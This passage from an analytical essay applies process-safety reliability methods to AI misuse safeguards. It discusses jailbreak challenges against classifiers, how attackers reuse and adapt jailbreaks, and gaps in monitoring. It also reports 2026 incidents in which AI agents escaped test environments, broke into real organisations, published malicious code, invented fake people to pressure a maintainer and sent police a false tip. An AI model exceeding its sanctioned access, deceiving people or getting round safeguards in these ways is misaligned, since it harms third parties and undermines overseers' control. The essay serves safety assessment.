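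The public challenge shows how much the choice matters. The table below counts only the universal jailbreak as a failure and treats each chat as one prompt. The last row assumes that a single project can use anything that anyone discovered during the week.

| One demand is | Demands | Failures | Failure rate | Equivalent band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 300,000 | 1 | 0.0003% | Beyond SIL 4 |
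| One person's whole effort | 339 | 1 | 0.3% | SIL 2 |
| One project that can use others' discoveries | 1 | 1 | 100% | None |

The last row comes from a single trial, which is too few for a reliable estimate, but it is the most relevant to a catastrophe. The 5% limit in the cyberattack example applies to whole attacks, so an analyst can't compare it with a failure rate per prompt.

Someone planning an attack can also try many prompts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep the risk over 100 attempts to 1%, the safeguard could have only about a 0.01% chance of failing on each attempt.

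Even repeating the same prompt can help an attacker, because a language model's output is usually partly random. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes tests in which many prompts produced no unsafe answers in up to three tries, but failures appeared with more repetition. Some failures remained with the randomness setting at zero. Three safe answers to a prompt rule out only failure rates above 63%, at 95% confidence.

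Repeated attempts also affect estimates for a whole project. Sharma and colleagues imagine a project with 50 steps, all of which must succeed. They assume that someone with an unrestricted model completes each step 95% of the time. With the classifiers in place, that rate falls to 77% under their assumptions, based on the answers that the most successful participant in the paid test got.

The chance of finishing all 50 steps falls from 7.7% to 0.0002%, a factor of about 36,000. The paper puts the reduction at five orders of magnitude. A safeguard with that effect would have a PFD of about 0.00003, which is in the SIL 4 range.

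This calculation assumes that nobody retries a failed step. If people can recognise a failed step and repeat it once with the same chance of success, the chance of finishing falls by a factor of only 13, from 88% to 6.6%. That corresponds to a PFD of 0.075, which is in SIL 1. Sharma and colleagues offer their model only as an illustration and acknowledge that people can often recover from errors.

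### A service under constant attack

A public AI service may face attempts to misuse it every day, so it resembles a safety function in high-demand mode. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates a service's failures by multiplying the failure rate per query by the number of queries, which it calls a first approximation that leaves out attackers who adapt. At one failure in 300,000 prompts, a service that received 30,000 hostile prompts a day would fail about once every ten days.

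A reusable jailbreak makes even that calculation misleading. Like a seized valve, the safeguard keeps failing in the same way until somebody repairs it. The PFD per prompt matters less than how often people find new jailbreaks and how long each one works. If no two jailbreaks are usable at the same time, then:

share of time the safeguard is open = new jailbreaks per year × days each stays usable ÷ 365

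Suppose people find four jailbreaks a year and each works for 30 days. The safeguard can then be bypassed 33% of the time. To reduce this to the 5% allowed in the cyberattack example, the developer would have to fix each jailbreak within about four and a half days. Fixing each one within a day would reduce it to 1.1%.

The calculation assumes that attackers start at random times, but they can also wait for a jailbreak. If an average of four new jailbreaks appear each year, there is a 98% chance of at least one in any given year. An attacker who hears about one could collect all the necessary answers in an afternoon and keep them after the repair. Against an attacker willing to wait, the safeguard's PFD could be close to 1 even if the developer always fixed jailbreaks within a day. Fast repair gives more protection when an attacker needs the model's help throughout a project, as in a long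 hacking operation.

### What a run without failures shows

The testing bound used for reactor software gives a simple rule at 95% confidence: after N attempts without a success, the failure rate is at most about 3/N. If 3,000 attempts all fail, at most 0.1% of future attempts should succeed. The rule gives very different results for Anthropic's tests depending on the unit:

- Nobody found a universal jailbreak in 198,000 attempts on the newest system, which limits the rate to 0.0015% per attempt, in the SIL 4 band.
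- None of the 183 active participants in the 2025 paid test found one, which limits the rate for that prototype to 1.6% per person, in the SIL 1 band.
- Nobody found one in 1,736 hours of attacks on the newest system, which limits the rate to 0.0017 per hour of attack. If one person attacked the service around the clock, this limit would be more than 170 times the highest hourly rate allowed for SIL 1.

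The figure per attempt looks good partly because it is calculated as if every attempt were independent. The attackers made about 114 attempts an hour, so many were probably small variations on earlier ones. If only one attempt in a hundred tested a new idea, the 198,000 would count as 1,980 and the limit would be 0.15%, in the SIL 2 band. Zhao makes the general point that 2,000 dependent observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent trials.

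The rule also requires future attempts to resemble the tested ones. At Sizewell B, engineers could list the events that might require a shutdown, such as a burst pipe. Attackers, by contrast, study the classifier for weaknesses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from small tests to large deployments, assuming that past queries will represent future ones. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary use, but attackers abandon methods that fail and repeat those that work.

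Suppose one hostile prompt in a million gets past the classifier. Someone then publishes that prompt, and half of the next week's attempts use it. The failure rate rises from 0.0001% to 50%, although the classifier hasn't changed. This is a systematic failure, like the pressure limit wrongly set at 12 bar, except that people recreate the triggering conditions on purpose.

Attackers also learn. If the four successes in the public challenge had come independently and at a steady rate, the chance of all four falling in the last two days of the week would have been less than 1%. Some delay was to be expected, because participants had to get through eight questions and Anthropic announced cash prizes only on the third day. Still, an assessor who used the first five days to predict the sixth would have predicted too few successes.

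Updates weaken the evidence further. The four systems in the 2026 comparison protected three different Claude models. The newest system includes a probe, and according to the Frontier Model Forum, developers generally have to retrain probes for each new version of a model. Repairs also change the safeguard itself. The software rules described earlier would restart the count of failure-free tests after each correction, so a classifier updated daily could never accumulate more than a day's tests. Restarting the count seems too strict for a small change, but someone would have to show how much of the old evidence still applied.

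Finally, the testers have to notice every failure. In the public challenge, an AI system graded the answers and refused to grade about 1% of submissions. Anthropic calculated that running the grader again would have changed 0.26% of all results. This error rate is nearly 800 times the 0.0003% failure rate per prompt, so such a low failure rate is not reliable unless people check the important cases. Anthropic did regrade submissions from the two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth.

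A long test that finds no universal jailbreak is still useful evidence of how much effort an attacker may need. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes using this effort in place of a failure rate per prompt. Paid attackers would try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer would plot the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent. The developer would then estimate how long real novices would keep trying and how much a successful one would gain from the model.

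Effort is a better measure when people can choose when to stop trying, but the developer still has to estimate how many people would try and how persistent they would be. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that red teaming, or attacking a system to test it, can measure how hard a dangerous capability is to reach, but relating this to overall risk needs more research.

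### The classifier against the three tests of a layer

In a LOPA, a protection layer must be effective, independent and auditable.

The classifiers come closest to passing the test of effectiveness. They can detect a dangerous exchange, decide to block it and stop the answer without human help. They must also act in time, since an answer may reveal harmful information before it is blocked. Sharma and colleagues checked this on about 10,000 answers. The system blocked 96.7% of them, but in 1.17% of all cases it let harmful text through before blocking the answer. Counting those cases as failures raises the failure rate from 3.3% to about 4.5%.

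The test of independence is much harder to pass, because the attacker who starts the accident also writes the text that the classifier reads. Unlike a pressure surge, which does not adapt to the sensor, an attacker can choose the wording that the classifier is worst at detecting.

The layers can also fail together. If two layers each fail on 1% of attacks and the failures are independent, both fail on 0.01%. Suppose instead that a tenth of each layer's failures are shared, the same 10% used earlier as the beta factor for a pair of valves. The shared failures let through 0.1% of attacks, and the independent ones add 0.008%. The total is about 0.11%, roughly eleven times the rate if all failures were independent.

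For AI classifiers, a beta factor of 10% could easily be too low, since a company may train several of them on the same kind of data. Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores that different classifiers gave to the same jailbreak attempts, and found that scores from two separate classifier models agreed more closely than those from the probe and a classifier model. Combining the probe with a classifier also blocked more attacks than combining two classifiers. These results are good evidence that different kinds of safeguard share fewer weaknesses, but estimating a beta factor would require counting the attacks that beat both layers and comparing them with the attacks that beat each one.

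An earlier experiment comes closer. Sharma and colleagues took a random tenth of the prompts from their paid test and tried them with different safeguards in place:

| Safeguards in place | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| The model's own training to refuse | 14% |
| Training and a prompt classifier | 2% |
| Training, a prompt classifier and an answer classifier | 0.5% |

The prompt classifier let through about one in seven of the attacks that had beaten the model's training, and the answer classifier let through one in four of those. An analyst can multiply these fractions because each describes attacks that had already passed the previous layer. Testing each layer separately and multiplying the results would miss the failures they share. But the fractions apply only to this collection of prompts, and they might be quite different for another group of attackers.

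The two stages of the newest system should count as one layer. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, so the classifier can't stop an attack that the probe misses. Both stages must work to stop an attack, like the sensor and valve in a shutdown function, so their failure rates add. If the probe missed 1% of attacks and the classifier missed 1% of those it received, the system would miss about 2%, but an analyst who treated the stages as independent layers would multiply the two rates and claim 0.01%.

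A fault in the surrounding software can defeat every classifier at once. In the 2025 paid test, Anthropic traced one apparent universal jailbreak to an error in how it had deployed the system. Cunningham and colleagues also found such faults during later tests, and warn that these faults can make even a perfect classifier useless. At Buncefield, a missing padlock similarly made useless a switch that might otherwise have worked.

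The classifiers partly pass the third test. Anthropic can record what they block, measure false refusals and pay people to attack them again. It has published enough numbers for outsiders to check some of its conclusions. But outsiders can't repeat all of the testing without Anthropic's cooperation, and the result depends on who does it. Participants in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak against the third system in the 2026 comparison, while experts outside the programme did, after considerable effort. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends keeping the attackers separate from the people who build the safeguards, so the two groups are less likely to share blind spots.

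The 4.4% success rate in the automated test would narrowly meet the 5% target from the cyberattack example if the attacks were representative and each attacker tried only once, though neither condition is realistic. HSE's factor-of-ten limit on layers that share parts with the control system seems reasonable for the classifiers and the model's training combined, but the resulting PFD of 0.1 would not meet the 5% target.

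### How much bans and repairs could help

Anthropic has a good reply to some of this. It kept the classifiers unchanged during the public challenge so that people could look for weaknesses in a single version. In normal service, it could watch for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, investigate them and fix any weakness it found. Participants also had a grader to check whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out.

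The 339 participants averaged nearly 900 chats each, and a ban could prevent that kind of persistence. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a person banned after five attempts has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 63% after 100 attempts. But someone who can open 20 accounts still gets 100 attempts, so the benefit of a ban depends on how hard it is to open another account.

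The developer also can't ban everyone a classifier flags. At the newest system's refusal rate of 0.05%, an innocent person who sent 1,000 prompts would have a 39% chance of triggering it at least once, if the errors were independent. A chemist would probably trigger it more often than a novelist. Bans do less to stop people from reusing jailbreaks than from discovering them, because someone who copies a working jailbreak may succeed on the first attempt, before the developer has any suspicious history to investigate.

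Clymer and colleagues propose testing bans separately. During the main test, the developer tells the paid attackers when it would have banned them, but lets them continue and adds time to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If an attacker needed 30 hours and would have received 12 bans, and replacing each account took five hours, the total effort would be 90 hours, three times the effort without bans. Bans might have less effect on someone with a supply of stolen accounts.

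Their example assumes that the developer needs up to a month to notice a rising risk and correct it. The length is arbitrary, but the developer must then estimate how much harm could occur in that month if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. The Frontier Model Forum's report also recommends monitoring safeguards after release, because they can become less effective as attackers develop new methods, but it gives no failure rates.

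To show how much these measures reduce the risk, a developer could collect and publish:

- how many attempts people make before a ban, and how many return with another account
- what share of successful jailbreaks its monitoring detects, and how soon
- how long each jailbreak works between its first use and its repair
- how often a small change makes a repaired jailbreak work again

The second figure is the hardest to get, because ordinary records don't include attacks that nobody noticed. A developer could have a separate team secretly carry out working jailbreaks and count how many the monitoring staff find. If the staff found all of 60 such attacks, the developer could claim at 95% confidence that monitoring misses no more than 5% of attacks like those. This would be a proof test for the monitoring system, although it would cover only the kinds of attack the team already knew how to carry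 out.

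## AI safeguard failure records and ways to set targets without failure rates

Anthropic's tests measured how well its classifiers held up against people it had invited to attack them. In 2026, several AI companies and a British government institute reported that AI agents had broken into real organisations, or tried to, without anyone asking them to. Agents are models that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser. Most of these attacks happened during tests. An engineer who wanted a failure rate for AI safeguards would naturally start with these reports.

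### What the 2026 reports count

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, ran hacking exercises 122 times with seven models in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs left the exercise and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

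AISI had left the internet connection open and switched off the developers' classifiers to test the models' full capabilities. Faulty prompts also made some runs look impossible to win without leaving the exercise, though AISI saw the same behaviour in runs with correct instructions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
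| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5 under these conditions would be 10% to 36%. But most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by one agent. That agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a code-sharing site, which later agents found and used. An analyst could reasonably count nine failures or something closer to one. The same choice arose in compiling the Norwegian reliability handbook, over sensor failures that repeated at a single facility.

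Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company searched the records of 141,006 past test runs and found six in which Claude broke into the systems of three organisations. The prompt had told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company. In one run, Claude published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the package registry removed it about an hour later.

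Claude broke into a real organisation's system in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, or about one in 23,500. This low rate doesn't show how often Claude breaks in when it comes across such a system, because the review covered every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of those runs involved an encounter with one. If 600 did, the failure rate in those runs was 1%, and if only six did, it was 100%.

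The count was also too low because Anthropic's first review had missed a batch of transcripts. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports a further break-in from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) covers disclosures by other developers and a later one by Anthropic:

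| Developer | Date of event | Made public | What the agents did | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | May | 18 September | Broke into three companies with guessed or exposed passwords | Hacking test run by a contractor, Irregular |
| OpenAI | 18 June | 24 September | Entered an Australian health statistics portal | Not given |
| OpenAI | July | 21 July | Broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Reduced safeguards, in a test environment that OpenAI believed was isolated |
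| Anthropic | 18 July | 9 October | Sent police a false tip about a murder | Inventing and trying out tasks on random web pages |
| Meta | Not given | 5 August | Broke into one company | Hacking test run by Irregular, with internet access open by mistake |

In a more recent case, the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task in October and repeatedly told them never to give up. The task was to get the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, from a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. The Russian-language account *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (andreyex.ru) reports that about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website on 20 October. Over three hours, Epoch AI logged 36,411 requests to a test address it had set up for them and 487 messages to its staff. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's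 Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

That is one failure, 40 or 36,411, depending on the unit. Counts in public registers also depend on the unit. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is an entry in a database of AI incidents, with a summary written by AI. It records as one item what Anthropic counts as three incidents in six runs.

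### Demands without a safeguard

Nearly all of these cases happened with the usual safeguards off. Counting them is like removing the shutdown valve at a petrol depot and counting how often the tank overfills. The count would give a demand rate, but not the valve's failure rate.

AISI's 10 runs in 122 are therefore evidence about the demand rate, which is how often a capable agent with a hard task and an open connection will do something a safeguard should stop. They don't show that classifiers fail 8% of the time, because the runs had no classifiers. The rate also applies only to those conditions, since an agent that books train tickets has far less reason to invent a fake programmer.

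Anthropic states that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did in its three incidents. This is a claim about the safeguards' probability of failure on demand (PFD), and Anthropic could test it by replaying the six runs with the safeguards on. Even if the safeguards blocked all six, the result would only show with 95% confidence that they fail on no more than 39% of such demands. This bound assumes that the runs are independent, but in four of them Claude attacked the same company in the same exercise.

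One safeguard, the models' own safety training, was present in all six of Anthropic's runs. In all four runs with Claude Opus 4.7, the model recognised that the target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. An internal research model stopped when it realised that the target was real, but it had already broken in. The count is six failures out of six only because Anthropic was listing break-ins, so a run in which Claude met a real system and left it alone would not be included.

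The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a period when Anthropic's weapons filters were missing from platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. We know how many conversations were unprotected, but not how many contained a dangerous request. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the missing filters increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

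A PFD calculation should include cases where the safeguard was missing. If, hypothetically, those 133 million chats were 1% of all the chats that needed the filters, and dangerous requests were equally common everywhere, the filters' average PFD could not be below 0.01, even if they worked perfectly wherever they were installed. Testing the classifier alone would never reveal this gap, however long the tests ran. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made other unknown gaps of this kind more likely.

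Some failures stay hidden for months, as a stuck valve can. Anthropic's earliest case in the first review dated from April, and staff found it on 24 July. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed anything. AISI's staff, by contrast, noticed the agents' activity within about three days and contained it within roughly an hour. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, but a list of known cases can't show how many opportunities agents had to do so or how many cases nobody noticed.

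### Seven break-ins and one contractor

The contractor Irregular was involved in tests that led to break-ins at seven organisations: three in Anthropic's first review, three in Google's and one in Meta's. An Irregular spokesperson said that Meta's case involved the same test-environment problem Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. The shared contractor is a reason to check whether Google's cases had the same cause, but it doesn't prove that they did.

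If one fault caused all seven, they are a single systematic failure recorded by three companies. An analyst who treated the companies as independent sources would greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence for a particular breakout rate.

Each company could have reviewed its testing arrangements carefully and concluded that a specialist contractor's isolated environment was a sound layer of protection. But its review would not have shown that competitors' tests relied on the same layer. To estimate the total risk, a regulator would have to ask all the developers which contractors, networks and tools they share.

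Blaming Irregular for all of this would be unfair. Anthropic describes a misunderstanding between the two companies and says it is making changes as if the responsibility were its own. Irregular's role also can't explain the AISI and OpenAI cases, because AISI opened the internet connection on purpose and OpenAI's agents found a previously unknown software flaw.

Weak monitoring was a more widespread problem. AISI discovered its incident because general security software detected traffic through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercises as they ran. Anthropic also says watching the logs in real time would have revealed the open connection sooner.

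### A limit on credit for unproven safeguards

More records of this kind may never produce a dependable failure rate. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that methods developed for random hardware failures don't suit AI, because AI systems fail systematically, through design faults. The 2026 cases mostly fit this description. For example, if a connection is open but everyone believes it is closed, every agent that looks for it will get out.

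A developer still has to decide how much to rely on its safeguards. It could borrow the IEC 61511 rule that limits the credit given to ordinary control systems and alarms, whatever their past record, though applying that rule to AI is an inference from process-industry practice. An AI version might credit all of a model's safeguards together with reducing the estimated frequency of harm by at most a factor of ten, unless the developer had evidence of specified kinds to support a larger reduction.

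In the cyberattack example, the developer tolerated 0.01 attacks a year and expected 0.2 without safeguards. Under the limit on credit, it could claim that safeguards cut this to 0.02 at best, which is twice the tolerance. It would then have to collect better evidence, restrict who can use the model, or hold the model back. On ordinary evidence, it could not release any model that would cause more than 0.1 attacks a year without safeguards. The limit therefore acts as a capability threshold that the developer can apply without knowing the safeguards' failure rate.

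The rule would also stop a developer from multiplying several doubtful figures. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites work by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. A training method reduced the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Under the rule, a developer could claim that full tenfold reduction. If it added a classifier that also seemed to stop nine in ten attempts, it would still get credit for a factor of ten, not a hundred, until it had tested the two together.

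To claim more risk reduction, the developer would need results from complete attacks, each by a separate attacker. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is at most 0.05 would take 59 such attacks without a success. It is feasible to pay for 59 serious attempts, but an assessor would have to agree that they resembled the attempts real criminals would make.

The problem with this proposal is its factor of ten, which may be generous for AI. IEC 61511 applies the limit to control systems and operators that engineers have decades of experience with, and a PFD of 0.1 is cautious for most of them. In AISI's exercises, with the classifiers off, the main safeguard left inside the agents was their training, and Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs. If some of those runs never tempted the agent to leave the exercise, its training failed in more than 21% of the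 runs where it was needed. Against a published jailbreak, a classifier's PFD can be close to 1.

A better rule would give no risk-reduction credit to a safeguard that nobody has tested under the relevant conditions, and credit of up to a factor of ten to one that has passed a modest test. This is stricter than IEC 61511. Developers would rightly object that it ignores safeguards that probably help, but they are also in the best position to run the tests.

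### Grading the work instead of the result

Safety integrity levels (SILs) pair a failure target with rules about how carefully people must design and check a system. AI companies could adopt the rules without the target. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, see a possible equivalent of SILs in two existing schemes, Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). They suggest that industry standards for the hazards these levels cover could clarify what developers do, though they acknowledge long-standing reservations about SILs.

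The three scales grade different things:

| | What determines the level | What follows from it | Numerical failure target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL | The risk reduction one safety function must provide | Rules for design, checking and testing | Yes |
| ASL | Dangerous capabilities that the model may have | A set of safeguards for using the model and protecting it from theft | No |
| CCL | A capability that could cause severe harm without safeguards | Plans for security and safe deployment | No |

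In SaferAI's terms, a CCL resembles a KRI threshold because it is a level of capability. An ASL is mainly a set of safeguards, so it resembles the paired KCI, but it gives no figure for how well those safeguards must work.

A plant can have a very dangerous tank and need only a SIL 1 shutdown function, because other layers already provide most of the risk reduction. The developers' levels have no equivalent step to account for other layers. Two models with the same capability would reach the same CCL even if one company offered its model only to 50 vetted laboratories and the other offered its model to the public. A SIL also applies to one function, such as closing one valve, whereas an ASL covers safeguards ranging from filters to data-centre locks. An assessor can't get a PFD for an ASL, because there is no single demand to measure it against.

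Anthropic's newer publications do not supply the missing number either. Its first Risk Report, issued in February 2026, rated the risk from its models as very low. After discovering the contractor chats, the company revised that rating to low, according to The Next Web. Neither rating corresponds to a frequency, so outsiders cannot tell how large the revision was or whether the safeguards now need to be ten times better.

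The argument for levels of rigour is that they could have caught many of the 2026 failures. Someone left a connection open, a review missed a batch of transcripts, and a company forgot that its contractors' platforms also needed filters. Good checklists catch such mistakes. For any test of a model that can hack, a standard might require a person outside the team to confirm that the environment is isolated, software to monitor every run live, and the developer to keep a list of every place where people can access the model. An auditor could check each of these without failure data.

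Other industries already grade work this way. In the car industry, ISO 26262 sets an automotive safety integrity level from three judgements: how badly someone could be hurt, how often the driving situation arises, and whether the driver could regain control. The American military standard MIL-STD-882E grades software by how severe the possible harm is and how much control the software has, and the grade determines how much analysis and testing engineers must do. The military scale would suit AI agents quite well, since an agent that can publish code without approval needs closer checking than one that only drafts it.

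Feakins and colleagues add that careful work has to start before a model exists. They complain that most safety arguments for frontier AI rest on tests of the finished model. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and flights without a crash are only part of the evidence that it is safe. For AI, the comparable decisions include what data to train on and whether to adopt a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

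However, Redmill's objection to SILs for software is stronger here. He doubted that following the right techniques shows that a program meets a given failure rate. Software engineers could choose their techniques based on decades of projects, while AI developers would have only a few years of experience to draw on, and their list could go out of date between one model and the next. AISI explains that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. A checklist written in 2025 could well have allowed that access.

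### Putting a number on confidence

Experts can also state how sure they are that a safeguard is good enough. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried this on part of a published argument that an AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They assessed the claim that the developer will take the model offline within seven days if criminals start using it for a new kind of attack. This claim depends on three others: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within the next five, and the company switches the model off within one more.

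Each claim needs evidence, and each also needs an assumption that the evidence is relevant. One further assumption connects the three claims to the conclusion, which makes seven components. If they are independent and all must hold, the confidence in the conclusion is their product:

confidence in the conclusion = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

To be 95% sure of the conclusion, the experts need to be about 99.3% sure of each of the seven components, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If they were 95% sure of each, they could be only 70% sure of the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify 99.3% confidence in a claim about what a company's executives would do in a crisis, and the full safety case has many more components.

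Confidence in a claim is also different from a PFD. An expert may be 95% sure that a safeguard fails on no more than 1% of attacks. If the expert is wrong, the true figure could be anything. Assuming the worst, that a safeguard which misses its target always fails, gives a bound on the overall chance of failure:

chance of failure ≤ confidence × claimed PFD + (1 − confidence)

With these figures, the bound is 0.0095 + 0.05, or about 0.06. Lowering the claimed PFD from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the bound only to about 0.05, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from doubt about the claim. To meet the 5% target in the cyberattack example with a claimed PFD of 0.01, the experts would have to be 96% sure of the claim.

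This gives a reason for the factor-of-ten limit, which had lacked one. If people are no more than 90% sure of an argument for a safeguard, then on the most cautious reading they can't credit it with a PFD below 0.1, however low the claimed PFD is. That reading may be too harsh. For example, if a safeguard that misses its target fails only 20% of the time, 95% confidence in a PFD of 0.01 gives an overall PFD of about 0.02.

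Obtaining the 95% figure is harder. Barrett and colleagues tested a panel of 50 copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini, which played roles such as economist and policy analyst and revised their answers over up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the forecasting site Metaculus, meaning they more closely matched how often the events happened. The panel then judged eight objections to the cyber safety case. It gave a 67% chance that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down and a 69% chance that serious attacks stay undisclosed.

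The answers varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points over ten repetitions. Barrett and colleagues value this reproducibility, which makes the procedure easier to check. But copies of the same model share the same training, so they can repeat the same mistake, as two level sensors from the same faulty batch can. Good calibration on questions about elections or technology is also weak evidence that a model will be well calibrated on whether a company will notice a new kind of cyberattack.

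For illustration, Barrett and colleagues gave a confidence of 60% to the claim that monitoring detects every new kind of attack within a day. That looks high to me after the 2026 incidents, in which Anthropic took about three months to discover some break-ins by its own agents, even though they happened during its own tests and it had full transcripts on file. The incidents are only a rough test of the claim and don't contradict it directly, because it concerns attacks by outsiders using a released model.

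Stated confidence is most useful for finding the weakest part of an argument. If the experts are 99% sure that the company can switch the model off in a day but only 60% sure that anyone will notice the attack, the company should spend its money on monitoring. Barrett and colleagues report that making the estimates can improve a safety case even when the final number is hard to believe. That number can mislead because it is the product of the confidence in each claim. Splitting a vague claim into ten careful ones adds nine more estimates to multiply and lowers the product, so a more thorough safety case can score worse than a sloppy one.

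### Accidents in which every part works

Analysts using LOPA start with something going wrong and ask which layers will stop it. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the American engineer Nancy Leveson developed, starts with who or what controls a process and examines how their instructions could make it unsafe. Its advocates point out that accidents can arise from interactions between parts that each do what their designers intended.

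An STPA team first names the losses it wants to prevent, such as a break-in at a company that has nothing to do with a test. It then draws the chain of control. In Anthropic's tests, the developer and the contractor set up the environment, the prompt instructs the agent, and transcripts and network logs tell staff what the agent did. The team takes each instruction in turn and considers four ways it could be unsafe:

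| How the instruction goes wrong | Example from the 2026 tests |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden data |
| Someone gives it when it is unsafe | The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access when it did |
| It comes too early or too late | Staff reviewed some transcripts about three months after the runs |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | AISI kept allowing open internet access as models became more capable |

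Finally, the team works out what could lead to each unsafe instruction. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open, and nobody had checked every route to the internet before the runs began. Two requirements follow from this, and neither needs a failure rate. Someone must try to reach an outside address before each test and confirm that the attempt fails, and software must stop the run if the agent makes an outside connection.

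This analysis also reveals a dependency between layers that a LOPA would probably miss. An analyst might have listed the isolated environment and the model's reluctance to attack real companies as separate layers, but the way the prompt described the first weakened the second. The prompt told Claude that everything it could reach was part of a simulation. When the isolation failed, that statement became false and gave Claude a reason to dismiss signs that its targets were real.

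A correction may also come too late to work. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic's later review of the AISI case found Mythos 5 very hard to turn away from its attack once the attack had begun, even after the company told the model it was dealing with real people. An STPA team would conclude that staff must be able to stop the agent without its cooperation.

Simon Mylius, who also worked on the confidence study, applied the method in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) to a published safety case for how a company could safely use an AI agent that might be working against it. He listed unsafe control actions, traced some back to possible causes, and concluded that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss. He recommends it as a supplement to capability thresholds and model tests. One worked scenario is encouraging, but it can't show how often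 the extra causes would have led to harm.

In the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, an analyst studies ordinary variation in how people and machines do their jobs. The analyst describes each activity by its input, its output, what must be true before it starts, what resources it uses, what controls it and how much time it has, then looks for places where small variations could reinforce each other. In the AISI exercises, a GitHub account was one agent's output and became a resource for later agents. The account, a hard task, an open connection and slow monitoring together let one agent's behaviour spread to other runs, which none of them would have done alone.

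Khlaaf recommends system-level methods for similar reasons, and adds that developers should first define the conditions under which a system is meant to operate. For a driverless car, these might be dry motorways in daylight. General-purpose models have no such boundary, which in her view makes their overall risk intractable to assess. An agent's boundary could be a list of approved websites and actions, and anything outside it would count as a demand on the safeguards.

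A developer cannot use these methods to decide when to stop. A thorough team can list hundreds of unsafe instructions, and it needs some idea of likelihood to decide which ones to deal with first. Khlaaf's example of a hazard, a language model whose biased output causes serious harm, has a likelihood rating of "occasional", defined as between one in 1,000 and one in ten. That is a hundredfold range, or two safety integrity levels. I also made my STPA table with hindsight, and a team working in March 2026 might not have thought to question a sentence in a prompt.

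Of the four substitutes, STPA is still the best way to determine what a safeguard must do. But it doesn't show how reliable the safeguard must be, so a developer would have to limit how much risk reduction it credits to the safeguard or collect better data.

### What a useful incident record would contain

Companies already publish accounts of individual incidents, some of them very detailed. A usable rate also needs information about the occasions on which nothing went wrong. For each model and type of task, developers would have to record:

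- the number of runs and the hours that agents worked, including uneventful runs
- which safeguards were on, what the agent could reach and what the prompt told it
- every attempt to go beyond the task, including those that a safeguard stopped
- which safeguard stopped each attempt and which ones had already failed
- when the attempt began, when someone noticed and when it ended
- any contractor, software, account or jailbreak that the case shares with others
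- how staff searched for cases, and what share of deliberately planted ones they found

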